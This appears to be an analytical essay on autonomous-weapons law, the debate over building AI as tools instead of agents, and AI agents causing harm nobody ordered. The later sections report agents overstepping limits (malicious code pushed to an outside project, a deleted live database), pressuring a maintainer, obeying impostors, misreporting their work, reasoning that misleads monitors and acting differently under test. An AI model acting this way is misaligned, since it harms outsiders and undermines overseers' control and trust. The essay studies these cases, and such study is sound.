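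State responsibility is a more promising reply, because it does not depend on finding a guilty individual. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, as the United States emphasises, and it can usually afford to pay. But this responsibility arises only if the state has breached an international obligation, and the United States holds that a malfunction is not in itself a breach. Victims can also rarely sue a foreign state, so they depend on their own government to take up the claim.

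Governments could close this gap by agreeing to pay for accidents regardless of fault. They did so for spacecraft in a 1972 convention, which makes a country that launches a satellite liable for any damage the satellite causes on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation and the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million Canadian dollars. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would let victims claim compensation even when nobody was careless. States would probably resist it, since no such rule covers ordinary bombs that miss their targets.

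### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for international humanitarian law, agrees with the United States that the law binds people and not machines. Unlike the United States, it concludes that because only people can make the judgments the law requires, they must not use weapons that leave them unable to do so.

The ICRC has asked since 2021 for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest. It maintained this position in 2025. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) added a recommendation to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks or radar stations. A house or a bridge can also become a lawful target if enemy forces use it, but a machine would have to understand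 the situation to determine whether they were still using it.

A ban on unpredictable weapons partly restates existing law, because a commander cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate if she has no idea what the weapon will do. An explicit ban would still help by giving officials a reason to reject such a weapon before anyone takes it into battle. The ban on targeting people is more controversial. It would apply even if a future weapon made fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers do, so the American argument about sparing civilians counts against it. In response, the ICRC objects on ethical grounds to leaving the decision to kill a person to a machine process. Its practical argument is that a person can surrender, fall wounded or stop fighting at any moment, while a tank remains a military target.

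### The agreed text of September 2026

From 2024 to 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a "rolling text", a draft list of what an agreement might contain. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), accepted the status claim outright. It states that international humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines", and that responsibility cannot pass to machines at any stage of a weapon's life.

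The draft also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It barred states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not comply with IHL, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than choosing between judgment and control.

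The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after several late cuts, including a paragraph on manufacturing. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the explanation given by Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened states' existing duties, so he removed the whole paragraph. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting.

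The fullest public account is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. It says the final text calls on states to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, to limit the types of target and the duration and area of operations, and to ensure, as far as feasible, that people can stop the weapons. The text also retains the statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines. But the International Committee of the Red Cross noted that the group had mostly confirmed the general principles of international humanitarian law and had not agreed on specific prohibitions. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but is not in the text.

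The group also settled which weapons it was discussing, in a description that excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day's session, In den Bosch explained that a particular enemy formation could count as a specific target, but a whole class of targets could not if the weapon itself selected which members to attack. The description therefore excludes the missile in the first American scenario but covers a drone that searches a town for fighters. It identifies the hard cases well, though the group agreed on few specific limits for them.

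The agreement on human control is also weaker than it looks. Türkiye joined the consensus but stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

### The review conference and the road to 2028

The CCW's parties held their seventh review conference from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. They endorsed the expert group's text and then had to decide what to do with it. On 4 November the United States had proposed a non-binding document, arguing that governments could put it into effect immediately and revise it as technology changed, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within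 about a year.

| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States' proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Proposal by Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Decision of the conference | An instrument whose legal status remains open | Report to the 2028 meeting of the parties | 10 a year |

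The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" instead, AFP reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, under which the experts only listed elements that an agreement might contain. They will now write the agreement itself, but they don't know whether it will be binding.

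The United States and Russia were the most prominent opponents of binding rules. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that IHL already applied, and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. Far more states support a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* lists 98 supporters as of halfway through the conference. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, had voted 163 to 5 to urge the CCW's parties to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among the nine that abstained.

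The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots called the agreed mandate "watered-down". These criticisms are fair because the parties postponed the main question, but the consensus rule made a stronger result unlikely while the United States and Russia objected. The opponents also made some concession by leaving a binding protocol possible.

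The experts will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027 and again from 30 August to 3 September. In their 2028 report, they must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They must agree on the report by consensus, so any country that opposes a treaty can block the recommendation. Supporters could avoid this veto by negotiating outside the CCW, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind them unless they joined it.

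## Proposals to build AI as a tool instead of an agent

Some AI safety researchers want developers to build AI as a tool, by which they mean a system that works out an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do about it. They call a system that acts on the answer itself an agent. In the American view at the Geneva talks, a drone that picks its own targets is still a tool, but these researchers would call it an agent. Sam Altman was describing a product when he told senators that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", whereas most of the people in this debate are recommending a design. Some of them think the leading companies are building something else.

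### Karnofsky's map program

The proposal is best known from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). In it Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on making superhuman AI "friendly". The institute expected such an AI to maximise some measure of success, and hoped to design a measure that matched human values. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He thought the institute had overlooked the safer option of building AI as a tool.

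Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. It isn't designed to maximise anything through her choice, so deceiving her would serve no purpose. Karnofsky said that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software allowed this, and that advanced AI probably would too.

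He also considered the objection that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

### What an explanation has to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that much of the difficulty lies in the step "summarise the plan for the user". A chess computer's reason for a move may be a search through billions of positions. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. The system therefore has to choose among explanations, which requires a model of the user and some criterion for a good explanation.

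A program could choose its explanations by their accuracy or by how good the outcome would be, but either of these obvious criteria can go wrong. Yudkowsky borrowed an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program accurately replies that he will die soon, having predicted that the reply will lead him to kill himself, which removes the disease at no cost. If the program instead chose explanations by their outcome, it might give a false one that led the user to the right action.

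Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software, arguing that software leaves decisions to people only where their advice is worth the delay. A car applies stability control without its driver's approval, and a trading program places orders without a person approving each one.

The objection about explanations applies to systems that choose their words for their effect on the reader. Google Maps doesn't do this, since it shows every route in the same format. Whether Karnofsky's proposal works therefore depends on how much useful information a very capable system can give people in a format that doesn't let it choose its words this way.

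### Bostrom's oracles and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared tools with three other kinds of system. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out one command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues broad goals without further orders. Oracles are the easiest of these to confine, but Bostrom saw problems with them too. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises his concerns that an oracle might manipulate people into asking easier questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Even an oracle that worked perfectly would give great power to whoever controlled it.

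Bostrom used "tool" to mean software that nobody had designed to pursue goals. He doubted that such software would stay safe once it could search widely for solutions. In one example, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning circuit was instead a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. That search had no goals, but a much more powerful search for a plan might find one that involved deceiving people. Bostrom concluded that it might be safer to build an agent on purpose, with goals its designers could inspect, than to let something like an agent emerge by accident.

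This assumes that designers can specify and inspect an agent's goals, which they largely cannot do with neural networks. The oscillator example also partly supports Karnofsky, because the researchers discovered the trick by examining the circuit, and a tool allows that kind of examination before anyone acts.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern first published "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" in 2016. The essay argues that people will not settle for tool AIs, even if safe ones are possible, because agents are more useful, learn better and outcompete tools.

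One argument for agents is that they are more useful than tools, because people want a task done rather than advice on how to do it. A person who approves each step also limits how fast the whole process can run. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed. The overseer may eventually make the results worse as well. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

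Gwern also argues that a system learns more from each example when it can choose its data. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat learns little from another dog, so it benefits from being able to request cats. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human Go games, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can do and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps.

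Competition then favors agents, because a firm or an army that uses them will outperform one that waits for human approval. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but expects the competitive pressure to continue.

The post *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what plan a tool might recommend. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources she has. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing she owns, so the best plan may be to let the tool act.

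Gwern's argument about usefulness is the most convincing. "Action" has two senses in the argument about learning. Choosing which part of a photograph to process is an action inside a computation, and it doesn't let a program send an email. AlphaGo played against itself without affecting anything outside the computers it ran on. A developer can train a system this way and still sell a product that only displays answers. The "trivial proof" is about ability, not safety. An agent that can decline to act may perform as well as a tool, but only the tool can assure a customer that the system won't act.

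### Drexler's bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case for an alternative. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a bounded task. One of those tasks would be to develop new services. The products would include agents, but progress would not depend on them.

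Drexler's main example is translation. Knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology makes a translator better, so a translation system might contain more knowledge about the world than any person has. But if its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, and then stop. Drexler concludes that an AI system can have broad knowledge without having broad goals.

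He also separates learning from use, which partly answers Gwern. A developer can collect data from thousands of self-driving cars, train a new version centrally and test it before release, so the cars do not have to improve themselves on the road.

Drexler also answers Yudkowsky's problem with explanations. A developer can score advice by how good the results would be if the client followed it, regardless of whether she does. A system trained this way is not rewarded for persuading her. But Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems with appealing messages, as it favours addictive games.

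More significantly, he also concedes that the same services would make dangerous general agents easier to build, and that somebody probably will build them unless others actively prevent it. He sees no clear line between a safe service and an unsafe agent, and warns that linked services might together behave like an agent even if none of them is one. For example, a company might connect a system that plans purchases to one that writes emails and another that makes payments. Each system has a bounded task, but an unwanted order would affect a supplier in the same way as if a single agent had sent it.

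### Bengio's Scientist AI

The most developed current proposal is by Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who supported California's SB 1047. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), the donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who had discussed tool AI with Karnofsky in 2011. LawZero has since received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

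In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. They analyse agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), and claim that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the actions to reporting probabilities. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do.

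Scientist AI's training data would also separate facts from claims. An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "this drug is safe" learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI would record which company made the claim and when, and would separately estimate whether the drug is safe. The aim is for the system to learn from what people write without picking up their motives.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a formal safety argument. Its central requirement is that training must never reward the system for the effects of its answers. For example, a system that forecasts share prices would lose points for a wrong forecast but gain none for moving the market. Formally, if the system's starting assumptions treat two futures as equivalent, swapping them must not change how training proceeds.

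A guardrail then checks each answer. The system estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without releasing the answer, and compares the two in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 without the answer and 1 in 100 with it, the odds rise about tenfold, or 2.3 in log-odds, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. Small increases can still accumulate. If 100 answers each added 0.05 to the log-odds and the effects simply summed, the risk would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 13 percent without triggering the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and require a separate check on the whole series of answers.

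Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous system:

chance of a dangerous system ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous systems, before training, among systems with about the same score on the training objective. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, but it is difficult to show that both numbers are small. The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and few of the possible error patterns are coordinated in the right way. The argument for a small *C* is that nothing in training rewards such a pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but according to the paper, neither number can be computed directly in practice.

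The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and agents that people build on top of the predictor. The last exclusion matters because, as the 2025 paper admits, a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do next and have another program do it. The proposed defence is to use the guardrail here too. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as "precisely the directions" of LawZero's current research. This fits the original plan, which allowed agents behind a guardrail, but it also supports Gwern's view that a system which only answers questions is not enough for most users.

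### Keeping AI a tool

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, physicists who help lead the Future of Life Institute (another LawZero donor), want governments to enforce the distinction between tools and agents. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argued against building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He proposed legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for developers of systems with all three properties. Tegmark's definition of a tool is looser than Karnofsky's. He counts even a self-driving car, which takes actions, as a tool if its maker can give very reliable guarantees that people will stay in control.

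The liability proposal fits the aim better than the computing limits do. A small model can become an agent if a programmer runs it in a loop with access to email, and a huge model that only predicts the weather might exceed the limits.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want AI to remain a tool but think this requires much less. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction for the foreseeable future and a recommendation. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and people to keep control through audits, monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes, without having to approve every action. They also expect companies that release unsafe products to suffer for it, as some self-driving car companies did after serious accidents.

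That last expectation is reasonable when an accident is visible and people can trace it to the company, but weaker when the harm falls on strangers who never learn which system caused it. The three parts of the thesis also need separate evidence, since Aguirre could accept the description while rejecting the prediction.

### What developers have built since 2012

Karnofsky's prediction held up well for about a decade. GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT were far more general than any earlier software, yet they only produced text and did nothing more until the next message, so general ability did not require a system built to maximise some measure of success in the world. But these models were much less transparent than Google Maps, because they did not list options with a score for each.

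Developers then turned language models into agents with little trouble. A language model's output is text, and a short program can run text as a command, as Auto-GPT did in 2023. Karnofsky had considered the separation between calculating and executing a safety feature, but it also made execution easy to add. He was also wrong that the likely motive would be a reckless grab for power. Most companies built agents because customers wanted finished work, as Yudkowsky's remarks about ordinary software had suggested.

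METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that an agent can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. For the best model in early 2025, that length was about one hour. In February 2026, METR estimated it at more than ten hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide margin of error because few of its test tasks were that long. An agent that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check its work, but nobody has to direct each step.

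Anthropic published usage data the same month that show how supervision of agents was changing. In the longest runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, the time the agent worked without stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they had moved from approving steps to monitoring the work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent activity through Anthropic's developer platform. Developers have since released more capable models, so agents probably work unaided for longer now.

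Gwern's prediction about usefulness has therefore been the most accurate, at least in programming. Other industries were adopting agents more slowly, which gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Drexler was right that most agents would perform a task and stop, but he expected many specialised systems, and a few general models now do much of the work. He also saw little extra value in general agents, which is hard to reconcile with the demand for them.

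It is less clear whether systems become agents even when nobody wants them to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training AI to be more effective also makes it more driven. It cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Bengio described more serious cases in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* in September 2026. But companies had also trained their models to act as agents, as the companion site says, so these cases cannot show what would have happened if the companies had tried to build tools.

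### How to test whether a system is a tool

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI system that recommends which supplies to buy, and calls it a tool. The company could break that description down into claims that an outside tester might disprove.

| Claim | Test | Result that would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot place an order | Trace its connections and try to make it buy something | An order goes through without a person |
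| Hospital staff make the decisions | Slip 100 bad recommendations in among the good ones | Staff approve most of them |
| The system is indifferent to the effects of its answers | Ask for the same forecast with and without a warning that a low figure will end its contract | The forecasts differ consistently |

Testing whether the system can place orders is ordinary security engineering. The test with bad recommendations measures the staff as much as the software. It matters because Karnofsky's design is safe only if somebody examines the answers. If staff approve 90 of the 100 bad recommendations, the system is making most of the decisions even though a person clicks the button.

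The claim that a system is indifferent is the hardest to test, because a model may recognise a test and answer differently in use. Bengio and colleagues say that their version of the property is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour alone. They suggest training many copies from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training scores. Finding many would disprove the claim that dangerous copies are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

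*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can correctly predict, for every possible agent, whether it is safe. The proof constructs an agent that runs the algorithm on itself, then makes a dangerous request if the algorithm predicts it is safe and a harmless one if the algorithm predicts danger. The paper adds that testing only a small collection of agents just moves the problem to deciding which agents the test works for. That claim is too strong for the hospital system, because its developer does not need a test for every possible program and can design one program with no connection to the ordering system.

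Such a result would apply only to the system as tested. If a hospital later connects the model to its payment software, the system can place orders even though the model's weights haven't changed. The developer would have to repeat the tests with the payment software connected, or state that its description of the product as a tool no longer covers that use.

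## AI agents that cause harm nobody ordered

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave an AI agent a security puzzle on a simulated network, and the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Nobody had told it to attack anyone outside the puzzle. The claim that people control what AI does is weakest in cases like this, where a person sets the goal and the software finds the steps. Such cases matter more now that developers have turned tools into agents, as Gwern predicted.

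### The July 2026 test

The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and had to retrieve a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the institute ran the task 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most they could do. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

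XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run, in which the model first tried permitted methods and failed. It then turned to a public project that it supposed the target network relied on, although the project's maintainer had no part in the test. The model submitted malicious code and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer refused it. The run ended only when the model used up its budget. The institute found no resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

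The institute was both the deployer and the user. It had left internet access open and had no system monitoring the runs in real time. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. Some runs had faulty instructions that prohibited the intended solution, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. General security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began.

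Experts disagreed about how much to blame the institute. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and several similar incidents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing firm Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but thought it also needed purpose-built monitoring. Both views can be right, because the institute had a scientific reason to use the open internet but not to go without monitoring.

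Anthropic had trained the model and let the institute switch off the filters. The company's first public statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), emphasised the test by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate agents safely. In October the company examined what the behaviour revealed about the model, which only Anthropic could change.

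### When the user says no

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against even a weaker form of the control claim, that an agent does what a sufficiently careful user directs. This weaker claim might survive if the institute had only forgotten to forbid the attack. The researchers, who worked at the institute, replayed the incident in a simulation that could not affect anyone.

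During a long task, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the code and added statements to its summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. When asked directly, the model usually said, with about four such statements added, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 statements. The researchers then added a section expressly forbidding the attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

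The prohibition worked most of the time, so the instruction missing in July might have made a large difference. With only 25 samples, the true failure rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. The researchers also note that a prohibition would normally be in the user's or deployer's instructions, which a model might follow more reliably than a summary. Still, a user who has expressly forbidden an act has done all she could be expected to do under the control claim. If a drill kept turning one time in eight after its operator released the trigger, it would be defective, and nobody would blame the operator for the damage.

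Järviniemi and colleagues describe the model's behaviour as a form of "motivated reasoning". For instance, Mythos 5 inferred from a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant that the project's maintainer must be an AI agent planted for the exercise, although many human programmers keep such files. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue.

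*Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes a slightly different explanation from Anthropic's researchers. They suggested that the model had a kind of "momentum" because its notes and earlier actions implied that somebody had approved its approach.

Under either explanation, a court should be careful with an agent's written reasoning. A developer might cite the statement "this target is simulated" as evidence of an innocent mistake, but the experiments suggest that the model produced such statements partly because they allowed it to finish the task. Such statements can also mislead a monitor that relies on an agent's stated reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

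The institute tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that it had built. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four, including three newer Anthropic models, did so in 1 percent or less. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and found that it made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

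According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have improved its newer models, while the institute says they may have behaved well because they recognised a test. The newer models raised the possibility of a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of samples. In 89 percent of samples, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its attacks may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

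If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, low attack rates in testing are weak evidence of how it behaves for customers. This matters for liability because developers will want to cite those rates as evidence of reasonable care. The published results also make it hard for developers to plead ignorance. Under an old common-law rule, a dog's owner who already knew it was dangerous is liable for a bite without proof of carelessness. After the incident reports of 2026, developers of comparable agents are in much the same position as that owner, at least on foreseeability.

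### Incidents outside testing

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used graphing program matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. He had reserved the task for human newcomers. The agent then published an article attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice against AI. Anthropic (2026) described the article as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

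The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone connect a language model to a computer and online accounts. Its operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said they had set the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, supervised it little, and neither ordered the article nor read it before the agent published it. But the operator had given the agent written personality instructions, which included not backing down when it thought it was right.

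If the account is true, the operator did not intend the attack but created the conditions for it. An operator who tells an unsupervised agent to stand its ground, and lets it publish under its own name, can expect it to get into a dispute with someone. She could have required her approval before each post. The developers of OpenClaw could foresee that some operators would be careless, but they could not supervise copies running on other people's computers. The company behind the language model may have been able to see the requests, but it would have had to recognise one hostile article among many ordinary ones.

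The user had far less to do with the harm in an earlier case. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools. He told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, including records of more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore it.

Replit developed the agent and ran the service. It knew that some of its customers could not check code, and it had let the agent work directly on live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. US courts look for this kind of alternative design in product liability cases. Lemkin could have kept his own copy of the data, so a court might have reduced any damages, but it could hardly have found that he directed the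 deletion.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures by giving OpenClaw agents email accounts, storage and access to a chat service, then inviting twenty researchers to interact with the agents for two weeks. Some behaved normally and others tried to cause trouble.

One agent agreed to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner. When she asked it to delete the email containing the secret, it could not, so it disabled its own email program instead. It reported success, although the message was still on the provider's server. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number but sent the number when a researcher asked for the whole email that contained it. In a third case, a researcher copied the owner's display name in a new conversation, and the agent accepted the impostor's orders.

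These case studies cannot show how often such failures occur, and the agents resisted some other attempts. But they raise a difficulty for the control claim, because "user" can mean several people. The agents took orders from their owners, from strangers and from people pretending to be their owners. When an agent reveals the bank details of its owner's friend to a stranger, the owner directed none of this, and the stranger directed only an innocent-looking step. The owner could have limited what the agent could read, and the developer could have made it check identities by something harder to copy than a display name, but the friend could not have prevented the leak.

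### Amazon v. Perplexity

A company can also defend itself by pointing to the connection between agent and user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose AI agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things for her. Perplexity argued that the agent works for its user and acts with the permissions she already has, so she may have it compare prices and place orders as she could herself.

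Amazon answered that a customer can use her own account but cannot let in a company that Amazon has told to stay out. It complained that Perplexity had disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon argued that a service that makes purchases for customers should identify itself and respect a shop's refusal, as a food delivery company should with a restaurant. It also relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a federal appeals court held that a company had broken computer hacking law by continuing to enter Facebook's site after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had given it permission.

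Judge Maxine Chesney accepted Amazon's argument in March 2026 and temporarily barred the agent. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). It thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, summarises the decision as finding that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

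Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). This latest ruling concerns only a temporary ban. The lawsuit continues, as Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) pointed out after the August decision.

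The court's reading of hacking law is sensible, since that law carries criminal penalties and is a harsh way to settle a retailer's dispute over its customers' software. Rijo goes somewhat too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents, because the court was predicting the outcome of one case. Amazon can also try to block the agent technically or enforce its terms against customers who use it.

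Perplexity's argument is about permission, which is different from direction. A person who lends her car key to a parking attendant permits him to drive, but she doesn't direct him to hit a wall. Similarly, an agent with a customer's login can place any order she could, including one she never wanted. If courts extended the reasoning from access to liability, she would pay for every mistake the agent made with her account, and Perplexity would avoid the losses as well as the hacking claim. The ruling does not require courts to extend it that way.

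### Four proposals, tested on one case

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to deal with harm that no person intended, and an invented case makes them easier to compare. During a flour shortage, a bakery asks an AI agent to secure a delivery. The agent writes to the supplier in the name of a rival bakery, cancels the rival's order and takes the flour. The rival loses $40,000 in sales. The developer and the bakery both took reasonable care, and neither could have foreseen the deception. In California, neither could defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but the rival would still need a basis for suing them.

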